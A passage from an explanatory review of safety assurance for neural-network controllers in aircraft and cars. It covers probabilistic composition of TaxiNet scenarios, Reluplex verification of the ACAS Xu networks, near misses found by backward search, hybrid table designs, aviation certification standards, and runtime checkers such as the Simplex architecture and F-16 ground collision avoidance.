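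They built an error table for each lighting condition and defined a *scenario* as 20 steps in one condition. The table below gives the highest probability of breaking either safety requirement during two scenarios in a row, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of becoming unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
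| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

In the last row, the model sets the lighting at random to bright or dark at every step, in the same proportions as the images, which is equivalent to using a single averaged table. The result is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for the dark. Engineers who saw only the 30.7% might reject the network instead of restricting it to daylight, as the separate figures suggest. Even 3.0% would be far too high for a real aircraft, but part of it may come from the up to 10% of starts in worse positions. Watson and colleagues also warn that the probabilities come from simplified models and deserve some scepticism.

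The second scenario starts wherever the first leaves the aircraft, so its failure probability can't simply come from a fresh start on the centre line. The composition rule deals with this by attaching a condition to each scenario. Suppose that:

- from any mix of starting positions that meets the first condition, the first scenario fails with probability at most ε₁;
- if it doesn't fail, it ends with a mix of positions that meets the second condition;
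- from any mix that meets the second condition, the second scenario fails with probability at most ε₂.

Then the probability that either fails is at most

1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂).

This resembles the multiplication Mobileye uses for its channels, but it doesn't assume that failures in the two scenarios are independent, because each bound covers every mix of starting positions that its condition allows, including whichever one the first scenario produces.

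In an example from the paper, an aircraft can start in one of two safe states, and a scenario fails 20% of the time from the first and 10% from the second. If neither state has a starting probability above 70%, the scenario fails with a probability of at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 17%. (The paper gives 15%, apparently by mistake.) When the scenario doesn't fail, the probability of each state is still at most 70% afterward, so the same bound applies to the next run. The probability of a failure is therefore at most 31% over two runs and 61% over five.

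If the same condition works for several scenarios, the rule covers them in any order. For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues found a condition under which any bright or dark scenario has at most a 30.6% chance of failing. After five scenarios the bound rises to 84%, which is too high to be of much use. With bright scenarios only, they could prove a bound of 1% per scenario, or about 5% after five.

Their other case is a simulated F1Tenth, a small racing car that uses a laser scanner and a neural network to find its position on a track. The scenarios are left turns, right turns and straight segments. The car's chance of failing is at most 6.9% over four right turns in a row, but at most 33.8% over four left turns. On straight segments, the probability of failure is proved to be zero, however many the car drives. The controller gets round every segment if it knows its true position and starts facing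 forward, so the designers know to look at the network's errors on left turns. The researchers also assumed that the controller always knows what kind of segment it is on.

Preparing the TaxiNet scenarios for this analysis took about 80 seconds on a laptop. Combining them takes almost no time, whereas a direct calculation for 64 bright scenarios took eight minutes. If engineers retrain the network, they have to measure new tables and repeat the preparation, but they can keep their models of the controller and the aircraft.

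### What the tables take for granted

All these results assume that the images used to build the tables are representative of those the aircraft will see. A bright table from one airport may be wrong at another with worn paint or a different surface, and the model checker cannot detect this. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) reviewed 104 papers that offer guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. They found that the papers often describe assumptions about sensing and perception too vaguely and rarely state assumptions about neural networks.

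Engineers can test this assumption with new data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each probability in the error table with a confidence interval, and the model checker uses the worst values within those intervals. The paper then uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the error rates there also fall within the intervals. In a simulated navigation task, this probability was between 65% and 78% for four data sets from the original environment, and zero for ten environments in which the position estimates were badly biased. The team left smaller biases out of the comparison because it couldn't classify them conclusively. The overall probability is a median over all the positions in the model, so the table could be wrong for nearly half of them without lowering it much.

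The other assumption is that a mistake on one image does not make the same mistake more likely on the next, because the network's output in these models depends only on the lighting condition and the aircraft's current position. This assumption was badly wrong for SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

In the toy example, suppose that on 10.7% of runs the sun blinds the camera for the whole run and the network always reports left. On other runs, it never reports left when the aircraft is turned right. The error table could then be the same as the one above. But every run with glare passes the limit after two steps, so the true probability is 10.7%, not the 3.3% the Markov chain gives. Over longer runs, the Markov chain can overestimate the probability instead. After five steps it gives 13%, while the true figure is still 10.7% because the runs without glare remain safe.

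Separate tables for light and dark solve this problem for lighting, because darkness then lasts for a whole scenario. But engineers have to think of each lasting cause and collect images for it, and they would need to record runs of consecutive images to find the causes they missed. The runtime check has the same weakness. It assumes that a new image passes 82.1% of the time no matter how many have just failed, but in steady glare every new image might fail.

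### Sampling landings instead

TaxiNet's tables depend on images from every position in the model. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Durand, Dubois and Moss, a team from the autonomous cargo aircraft developer Xwing and Stanford University, use a simulator to search for the conditions in which a network fails. The network finds the corners of a runway during landing, and ordinary software then uses the corners to work out the aircraft's position.

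The hazard analysis allows the network to miss the runway in at most one approach in 10,000. This limit is much looser than the one-in-a-billion limit for a catastrophic failure, because the aircraft also has satellite and radio guidance and other parts check the network's output. Here, dividing the system gives the network a target that 30,000 random approaches without a miss could support.

*Bayesian safety validation* aims to use far fewer simulations. Engineers describe the landing conditions by a few numbers, such as distance from the runway and angle of descent, and state how likely each value is in service. The simulator produces an image for one combination of these values, and the network either finds the runway or misses it. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict where else the network will fail, and the algorithm chooses the next combination based on these predictions.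 The engineers then weight the predicted failures by how often those conditions occur.

In the published example, the estimated failure probability after 33 rounds was 0.58%, 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues had deliberately stopped the search early to show what engineers can do with a bad result. Engineers could retrain the network for the conditions in which it fails, or use it only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit. Narrowing the operational design domain this way means the aircraft must rely on its other guidance further out.

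This approach shows where the network fails, which a table of averages can hide. It needs fewer tests because engineers assume that similar conditions give similar results. It can't find failures caused by anything they left out of the description, such as snow on the runway markings, and the example varied only distance and angle. Each test also uses a single view of the runway, so the result is the share of views in which the network fails. Engineers still have to work out how several misses in a row would affect a landing, which the closed-loop models of TaxiNet are meant to address.

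### Proving the controller's code

The TaxiNet studies analyse a simplified model of the controller, and the program that runs on the aircraft might behave differently. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoSaFe, which checks a controller's program directly. The paper applies it to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, and to lane keeping.

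CoCoSaFe gives each controller a contract based on an *invariant set*. For cruise control, this would be a set of speed and distance combinations that the car never leaves as long as the controller responds correctly. If a tool shows that one step of the program always keeps the car inside the set, the same argument applies to every later step, so the proof covers a drive of any length. Distance and lane position have their own sets, so engineers can verify the two controllers separately. If a controller is a neural network, the method divides the proof into three steps and uses a network verifier. The proofs take minutes.

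Such proofs are far easier for a controller, whose input is a few measurements, than for a network that reads images. CoCoSaFe provides the first half of the assume-guarantee rule for real code. If a camera overestimates the distance to the car ahead, the program can behave exactly as proved and still hit that car.

### What an interface has to carry

TaxiNet passes two numbers to the controller. Newer systems may use foundation models that describe a whole scene in words or symbols, which are easier to misinterpret. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) say that the interface should then specify the format, the meaning of each term, the units and coordinates, and how long the information is valid. It should also include a measure of uncertainty, a record of the evidence behind each statement, and a way to report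 that something is unknown.

For example, a model that reports a pedestrian should also report the place and time the detection applies to, how certain the detection is, and under what conditions it is reliable. Otherwise, later parts of the system will treat a guess as a fact. Zheng and colleagues expect foundation models to help engineers draft such contracts, but want independent checks of every draft. They also want engineers to update the contract whenever the model, its training data or its operating conditions change.

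TaxiNet's interface has units and coordinates but no way to report "unknown", so the controller receives a position in the same form whether the image is dark or bright. With that option, the aircraft could slow down or stop when the position is unknown. The network or some other part would then have to recognise images the network can't read, and testers would have to measure how often the network still gives a confident position for one of them.

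## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers computed a large table of what the aircraft should do in each situation, and researchers later trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. The table provides the right answers for the networks to match, whereas nobody can write down the right answer for every image that TaxiNet's camera might take. The ACAS Xu networks take a few numbers as input instead of an image, so they can be small, and they have become one of the most popular test cases for tools that prove properties of neural networks.

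### From one table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. ACAS X is its planned successor, and the version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises turns. The neural networks cover only the turns. Once a second, the system takes seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's own previous advice. It then gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right.

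The table takes up more than 2 GB (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*), even after its developers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the 512 MB of memory in the latest versions of one flight management computer.

Researchers first trained a single network to replace the table, then replaced that network with 45 smaller ones. Each handles one combination of the previous advice, which has five options, and the time to loss of vertical separation, which is set to one of nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. That leaves five inputs for each network. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,300 weights. It scores each piece of advice, and the system follows the one with the lowest score. The 45 networks together have about 600,000 weights and fit in less than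 3 MB.

Each of the 45 networks covers its own share of the situations, and only one runs at a time, so they neither form a chain nor back each other up. The researchers split the network to make lookups faster, but this also helped with verification. Each extra unit can double the work of a proof, so small networks are much easier to check. Engineers can also write a requirement that applies only after certain advice. If one network fails a check, they can retrain it without losing the proofs about the other 44.

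### How Reluplex checks a network

Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called a *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the ReLUs, the network would be a set of linear equations, and a standard method called simplex could quickly determine whether any input within given limits leads to a given output. But each ReLU has two cases, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

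Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a tool that extends simplex to handle ReLUs. It searches for a counterexample, an input that meets a property's conditions but gives an output the property forbids. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the search with a network that has one input and two hidden units. The first unit receives the input *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. Can an input between 0 and 1 give an output of at least 0.5? Reluplex starts with every value at zero and repairs one problem at a time:

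1. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The first unit must then pass on 0.5, but it still receives 0, which breaks its ReLU. Reluplex raises what it receives to 0.5.
3. The input must therefore be 0.5.
4. The second unit then receives −0.5 and passes on 0, so everything fits.

Reluplex can find an input without treating the two cases of any ReLU separately. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after several attempts to repair it have failed. As it runs, it also narrows the range of values that each unit can take, and a unit that can no longer be negative has only one case left. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

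### What Reluplex proved

Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols, if

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, *v*ₒ ≥ 980 and *v*ᵢ ≥ 960,

then

*y*(clear) > min{*y*(weak left), *y*(weak right), *y*(strong left), *y*(strong right)}.

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction of the intruder and ψ its heading, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading. The speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, *v*ₒ and *v*ᵢ, are in feet per second, and *y* is the score. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applies, in a total of 7.8 hours.

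The property does little to prevent collisions. The two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second. If they are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other in under a second, whatever the network advises. The proof shows that the network's output is sensible in this situation, but a safe system would have turned the aircraft much earlier.

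The table gives the results for all ten properties. The times cover only the checks that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
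| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
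| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The requirement was at fault here rather than the networks. The failure of property 8 was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed this, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

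Reluplex never finished checking property 7, which covers almost every input the network can receive. The proofs it did finish are not quite certain, because Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues could limit the rounding errors but could not rule out that they affect a result.

### Verifiers since 2017

Many newer tools calculate limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. If the limits are too loose to show whether the property holds, a tool divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again. One such tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the annual competition for network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024). Many verifiers now accept networks and properties in the same file formats, so engineers can try several on one problem. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the Reluplex approach to convolutional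 networks, a type often used for images.

Large networks remain hard to verify. Christensen and colleagues note that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, and they cite a comparison of verifiers on collision-avoidance networks in which no tool could both settle every question and handle large networks. Verifiers can give strong guarantees for selected properties, but Christensen and colleagues found no case in which anyone had used them to show that a network agrees with the complete table.

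### From safe advice to safe flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but an encounter is a closed loop in which the networks give new advice every second. Showing that the aircraft stay apart requires connecting the proofs about the networks to a model of how the aircraft move, as in the assume-guarantee proofs for TaxiNet. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also distinguishes guarantees at one instant from guarantees over time.

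In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) worked forwards from the start of an encounter. They divided the possible situations into small cells and used network verifiers to find all the advice a network could give in each cell. From this they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated the calculation to cover every way an encounter could unfold. They proved the safety of two systems inspired by ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

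Both proofs assume limits on how the aircraft move. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed these limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. They could restore safety by changing the networks' scores, for example to make warnings more likely. The system for turns was simpler than the 45 networks. Its networks had half as many units per layer, and both aircraft flew at fixed speeds of about 200 feet per second. The analysis still took 227 hours of processor time.

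The cells also cause false alarms. If a network might give either of two pieces of advice somewhere in a cell, the method must treat both as possible everywhere in that cell. An unsafe path between cells may therefore not correspond to any real flight.

### Working backwards from a near miss

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original 45 networks by working backwards from every possible near miss, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart. For each one, they looked for a flight that could lead to it. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

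To make the number of cases finite, they rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees before passing them to the network. This gave 1,267,200 groups of near misses. For each group, their software:

1. calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier;
2. runs the networks on each rounded situation and keeps only those in which they would have given the advice that leads to the near miss;
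3. repeats this, second by second, until no situations are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (18.5 km), where the system switches on.

If the software gets back to that distance, it has found a complete flight from a valid start to a near miss in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replay the flight with the original networks and exact numbers to check whether the near miss still happens. The method runs the networks without analyzing their internals, so it can handle networks of any size or type. But it works only with few inputs, because each added input multiplies the number of rounded situations.

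They had expected to prove the system safe. Instead, they usually found a real near miss in less than a minute.

In one example, the aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second (125 km/h) and an intruder approaches from behind at the same altitude, at 1,100 feet per second (about 1,200 km/h). Based on the published positions and speeds, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. For the first seven seconds, the system advises "clear of conflict". Then, with the intruder still 54,540 feet away, it advises a weak right turn. The aircraft turns almost 90 degrees to the right, into the intruder's path. A minute after the start, they are 254 feet apart, a near miss caused by the system's advice.

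Reluplex had proved property 6 for the network that first advised the turn. In words, property 6 is that the network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, but the formal definition is much narrower than that sounds. It covers only intruders at least 12,000 feet away that are flying within 0.3 degrees of the direction opposite to the aircraft's. This intruder was flying in nearly the same direction as the aircraft, so the proof is still correct.

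In another near miss, one aircraft is changing height relative to the other. As the time to loss of vertical separation falls from 75 seconds, the system switches among ten of its 45 networks for advice. No check of a single network can cover that sequence, so dividing the work this way can hide such a near miss.

Bak and Tran consider the interface a likely cause of a third near miss. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so when an intruder directly behind the aircraft moves slightly to one side, the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other. In this 159-second encounter, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" at exactly this jump, a few seconds before the near miss.

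The rounded system has been proven safe for part of its range. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no near miss is possible under the proof's assumptions. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks allowed a near miss. The proof doesn't automatically apply to the original system, which doesn't round its inputs, but engineers could add the rounding to the real system, which would make its advice slightly less precise.

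Random simulation is much less effective at finding such cases. Developers originally tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions, drawing speeds and directions at random from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near misses. When one aircraft was changing height relative to the other, there was about one near miss in every 14 batches. In the simulated near misses, the aircraft using the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a near miss in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

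These networks are an early research prototype, and some of the speeds are extreme. But the developers trained the networks for a range that includes those speeds, so an assurance case would have to exclude them or show that the system can handle them.

### Keeping part of the table

If the table already contains the right answers, engineers can keep its entries for the situations that the networks get wrong. Damour and colleagues (2021) propose such a hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. A network passes the check for a box if all the advice it gives inside the box is advice that the table also gives for that box. They store the table's entries for every box that fails. In flight, a small *check module* looks up whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If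 it does, the aircraft follows the table. Otherwise, it follows the network.

Damour and colleagues first checked the boxes with DeepPoly, a fast tool that either proves that a box passes or is inconclusive. They then checked the remaining boxes with Reluplex and a similar tool. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes, and the slower tools took 48 to 56 hours, depending on the network design. The hard boxes were mostly those in which the aircraft has to turn.

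The networks match 95.4% or 95.8% of the table's entries, depending on the design. The share of boxes that pass is higher, because a box on the boundary between two pieces of advice allows either. Christensen and colleagues report that the stored boxes take up 162 kB in one design and 39 kB in the other, while the original paper gives about 4 kB for both. Each stored box takes at least 24 bytes, so even 162 kB could hold only about 2% of the 304,000 boxes, which leaves at least about 98% to the networks.

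Damour and colleagues give the full table's size as 4 GB. Their smaller design would use about 97% less memory, at about 122 MB, almost all of it for the networks. Katz and colleagues report 3 MB for 45 networks of the same shape, which is hard to reconcile with the 122 MB figure, but both are far below 4 GB.

The comparison somewhat favors the hybrid because the hybrid covers much less than the table. Damour and colleagues checked only aircraft at the same altitude flying at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. Covering all speeds at that altitude would take 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many as they checked, and at the same rate the slower tools would need eight or nine months on the same hardware. Damour and colleagues chose the two fixed speeds because these are usually the worst case. In many of the near misses that Bak and Tran found, however, a slow aircraft met a fast intruder,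 which this check doesn't cover.

Even a complete set of boxes would show only that the hybrid gives the same advice as the table. If the table also advised a right turn in the encounter with the fast intruder from behind, the hybrid would reproduce the near miss. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so their result doesn't show whether it did. Damour and colleagues also compare the two systems in simulated flights, but someone still has to show that following the table keeps aircraft apart.

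Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for two simplified, open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every point of a fine grid and stored each point where the advice was wrong, rather than proving that whole boxes pass. In the best designs, the networks were right on at least 97% of the points. The hybrid for turns used almost a thousand times less memory than its table, and the hybrid for climbs and descents used more than ten times less. Checking grid points is much simpler than a proof with Reluplex, but it guarantees nothing between the points unless the aircraft rounds its inputs to the grid, as in Bak and Tran's method. The study also used smaller tables than the full ACAS X, whose tables are up to 10,000 times larger.

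### What aviation rules allow

The *development assurance levels* in aviation rules run from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, to E, for failures with no effect on safety, and higher levels require stricter development and checking. Wrong advice from a collision-avoidance system could be catastrophic. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted learned components into the existing processes only up to level C, for example with a network that reads runway signs. They consider the standard methods insufficient for levels A and B.

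With the hybrid, less of the system needs new methods, because the stored table and the check module are ordinary software covered by the existing standard, DO-178C. Damour and colleagues argue that the table can serve as the requirement for the networks, since authorities have already accepted it as a standard. Checking every box then shows that the network meets this requirement wherever the aircraft uses it, which is much stronger evidence than testing a sample of inputs.

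This argument depends on the check module working. If it fails, the aircraft may follow a network in situations where engineers know the network is wrong. Engineers would therefore have to develop the module to the level required for the whole function. The module is much easier to verify than a network, though, because it only looks up boxes in a list.

ACAS Xu networks can be checked against a table of right answers, which few learned components have. Pagetti (2022), who worked on the hybrid, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for this reason. Aviation rules also have to cover networks that read camera images, for which no such table exists.

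In Europe, those rules are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on AI in March 2024 and a proposed third issue in June 2026. Its framework has four levels of AI, from 0 for processing information to 3 for advanced automation with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026). An unmanned aircraft that turns by itself would be at level 2 if a person oversees it and at level 3 if nobody does. In the guidance, EASA asks developers to show that a network performs reliably throughout its operational design domain, and Christensen and colleagues argue that a hybrid meets this requirement by design.

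In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. In a summary of its AI work for a conference in September 2026, EASA listed the first proposal but not the second.

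A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is writing an aviation standard for machine learning, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when publication was planned for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for a supporting document. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* already applies the expected requirements to ACAS Xu. Until the standard is published, developers have established standards for the table and the check module but not for the networks.

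## A simple checker beside a complex controller

The hybrid collision-avoidance system has a small check module that switches to the stored table wherever engineers know a network is wrong. Most learned controllers don't come with a list of known mistakes, but the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, doesn't need one. It lets an unverified controller run the system for as long as a simple, verified backup could still take over safely. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

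Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with programs that sort a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast one if they restrict it to rearranging the items, so that it can't add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to confirm that it is sorted. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct however the fast program works, and would be even if a person did the rearranging in its place.

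A single steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because its effect depends on what happens afterwards. Sha's checker therefore rejects a command if it might take the system beyond the point where the backup can stabilise it. The checker allows any other command, even if nobody can tell whether it is the best one.

The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses the older 747's control laws, which engineers had relied on for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the second one can handle.

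### Why the proof can leave out the complex controller

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states in which nothing bad has happened yet from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. The checker therefore needs a *recovery region*, the set of states from which the backup can keep the system from harm indefinitely.

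At each control step, the checker does the following:

1. It predicts the state that the proposed command would produce by the next step.
2. If that state is inside the recovery region, it lets the command through.
3. If not, it uses the backup's command instead.

Suppose the system starts inside the region. The checker lets a command through only after testing that it keeps the system there, and the backup keeps the system there once it is in control. The same holds for every later step, as in CoCoSaFe's proof for cruise control, so the system never reaches a harmful state.

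The unverified controller affects this proof only through the commands it proposes, and the check covers any command, so engineers can retrain or replace a network without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof doesn't get harder as the controller gets more complex. The backup can also be far less capable than the main controller. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the two don't have to provide the same functions, so a backup for a delivery robot might only stop the robot.

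The proof doesn't show that the system is useful, since a controller that kept proposing dangerous commands would leave the backup in charge all the time. It also assumes an accurate model of how the system moves. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the checker or the backup, and that both must always run on time.

Finding the recovery region is often the hardest part. Engineers can calculate it in advance, which leaves little work for the checker, but for complex systems the methods often find only part of the true region, so the backup takes over when it doesn't need to. Alternatively, the checker can simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every step and see whether it ends safely. This works for more complicated systems, but the predictions get less accurate the further ahead the checker simulates. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions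 of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also identifies describing this region as a main constraint on the switching rule. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a switching rule for each use.

### How much distance a car needs

For a car, full braking is a simple backup, and the recovery region is defined by a distance. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, includes a rule for calculating it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) note in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that no driver can rule out every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car is never to blame for a collision. A following car must keep enough distance to react and stop in time, even if the car ahead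 suddenly brakes as hard as it can.

If the obstacle ahead is stationary, the required distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*,

where *v* is the car's speed, ρ its response time, *a* the hardest it can accelerate and *b* its braking. At 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s², this gives

10 + 0.4 + 38.5 = 48.9 metres.

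The 2017 paper treats the car as if it travelled for the whole response time at the higher speed it reaches by the end, which gives 49.3 metres. It also adds half the length of each vehicle.

The first two terms give the distance the car travels in the half second before the brakes act. The planner is still in control during that time, so the rule is based on the worst case, in which the car accelerates as hard as it can. The engineers don't need to know anything else about the planner. The last term is the distance the car needs to stop from its new speed of 21.5 metres per second.

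If the obstacle is another car travelling at 20 metres per second with equally good brakes, it will cover 33.3 metres while stopping, so a gap of 15.6 metres is enough.

The result depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², a car that starts to respond 48.9 metres from a stationary obstacle could hit it at 12.4 m/s, or about 45 km/h. Engineers can use a lower braking figure in the rule, but the car will then intervene earlier on dry roads too, unless it can detect when the road is wet.

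### An automatic pull-up for the F-16

The best-known checker of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, monitors a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning his F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

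The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, says it uses satellite navigation to locate the aircraft and a digital map to find the terrain around its present and projected path. If a collision is imminent, an autopilot takes over. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes such systems in general as returning control to the pilot once the aircraft is heading clear of the ground. If the pilot were still unconscious, the system might have to take over again.

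Needless pull-ups would be a serious problem for a fighter, because its pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that intervened whenever the aircraft neared terrain would disrupt this flying. Defence Blog reports that pilots can override the F-16 system. They might do so too readily if it often interrupted them without reason. AFRL says the system waits until the last instant to act. This leaves the pilot free for as long as possible, but reduces the margin for an error in the map or the aircraft's position.

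Before the Air Force adopted the system, test crews flew 141 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if every recovery succeeded, the 3/*n* rule would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 500.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground and claims that the system can prevent 98% of those. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The rescues are strong evidence that it works in real emergencies, but they don't show how often it pulls up needlessly.

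### Learned controllers in the X-62A

Learned software flies the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, while safety pilots on board supervise and can disengage it with a switch. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, an article from a company that sells flights in fighter jets, reports more than 60 flights between December 2022 and early 2026. In September 2023, the software fought a mock dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16, and in early 2026 it evaded a simulated missile. According to MiGFlug, the safety pilots never had to use the switch.

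By the 3/*n* rule, 60 flights without a disengagement support the claim that pilots would need the switch on fewer than about one flight in 20, provided the flights were alike and the software didn't change. The flights are weaker evidence that the pilots would have caught a mistake, because apparently none occurred.

Unlike with a Simplex backup, nobody has also proved when a safety pilot can still recover. MiGFlug reports that the software flew nose to nose with the other aircraft, as close as 2,000 feet and at up to 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a pilot has hardly any time to notice an error and react.

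### A standard for unverified functions

ASTM, an American standards organisation, first published F3269, its standard on runtime checkers, in 2017. It wrote the 2021 edition mainly for unmanned aircraft with functions, including learned ones, that engineers can't certify by the usual methods. The standard calls for a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. It also requires an *input manager*, which checks the data before the monitor uses it.

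Engineers have to establish the conditions in which each part works. The aircraft may fly only where at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one recovery function can deal with it. For example, a pull-up that needs 500 feet of height is no help at 300 feet, even if the monitor detects the danger. ASTM also recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing the system from switching rapidly back and forth. It warns engineers not to use a checker to make up for a badly designed main function.

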